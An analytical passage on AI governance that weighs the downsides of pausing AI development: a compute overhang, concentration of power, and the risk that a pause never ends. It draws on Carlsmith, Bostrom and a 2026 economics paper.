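A pause can succeed for a while and still make the race that follows more dangerous. Suppose governments ban large training runs for five years, but factories keep making chips and the world's stock doubles every year. When the ban ends, developers could use 32 times as much computing power as before. If better algorithms also halved the computing power needed to train a given model every year, the combined effect would match a 1,024-fold increase in computing power. Without the ban, developers would have reached that level through several generations of models, and could have learned from the faults of each.

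People call this stored-up capacity an "overhang". The arithmetic is sound if chips and algorithms keep improving, but nobody has seen what happens when a long pause in AI ends, so we don't know how large the jump would be. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, and algorithms might improve more slowly. The overhang is a strong objection to an agreement that restricts only training, but a weaker one to *Plan A*, which also controls the supply of chips.

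Carlsmith's most serious worry about successful restraint is that it could concentrate power. Domestic regulation worries him less, because a regulator can approve AI systems without owning any, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. Countries have no neutral regulator that they all trust. Governments might therefore merge their AI projects into one, or let a single country enforce the rules with overwhelming military force. Whoever controlled that project or that force could abuse it. Bostrom adds that a national pause with an exemption for the armed forces could move AI into secret military programmes and make a coup easier.

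The evidence is mostly theoretical, and some of it favours restraint. A race could concentrate power as badly as restraint could if one company or country won it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence. In a large enough market, the firms race even though they can expect success to leave them worse off. Consolidation and limits on the firms' resources improve welfare in some versions of the model. Having fewer developers may therefore make AI safer but give those that remain more power, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who can hold them to account.

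The last harm is a pause that never ends. Bostrom compares it to standing beside cold water and repeatedly deciding to swim a little later. Officials who were neither old nor ill might postpone a launch for decades, and their successors might do the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one country or international body controlled the decision.

Some pauses have been temporary, while others have become permanent. Biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on some genetic research within a few years, once they had agreed on safety rules. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down several nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months and never restarted them. Superintelligence might be more valuable than anything the biologists or Germany gave up, so the temptation to resume would be much stronger with AI.

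Critics who raise this objection also have to be careful about claiming that any agreement would soon collapse, because the more likely that is, the less likely the agreement is to last for ever. If an agreement has an 80 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years, it has at most a 20 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

The harm from an endless pause again depends on whose interests count. For people alive today, it could remove their only chance of a much longer life. For civilisation, a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year would take nearly 700 years to add up to the 50 per cent risk assumed for the race. Carlsmith still thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, though he doubts anyone could enforce such a decision.

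Governments can make an endless pause less likely by setting an expiry date, or by agreeing in advance what evidence would let development resume. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.
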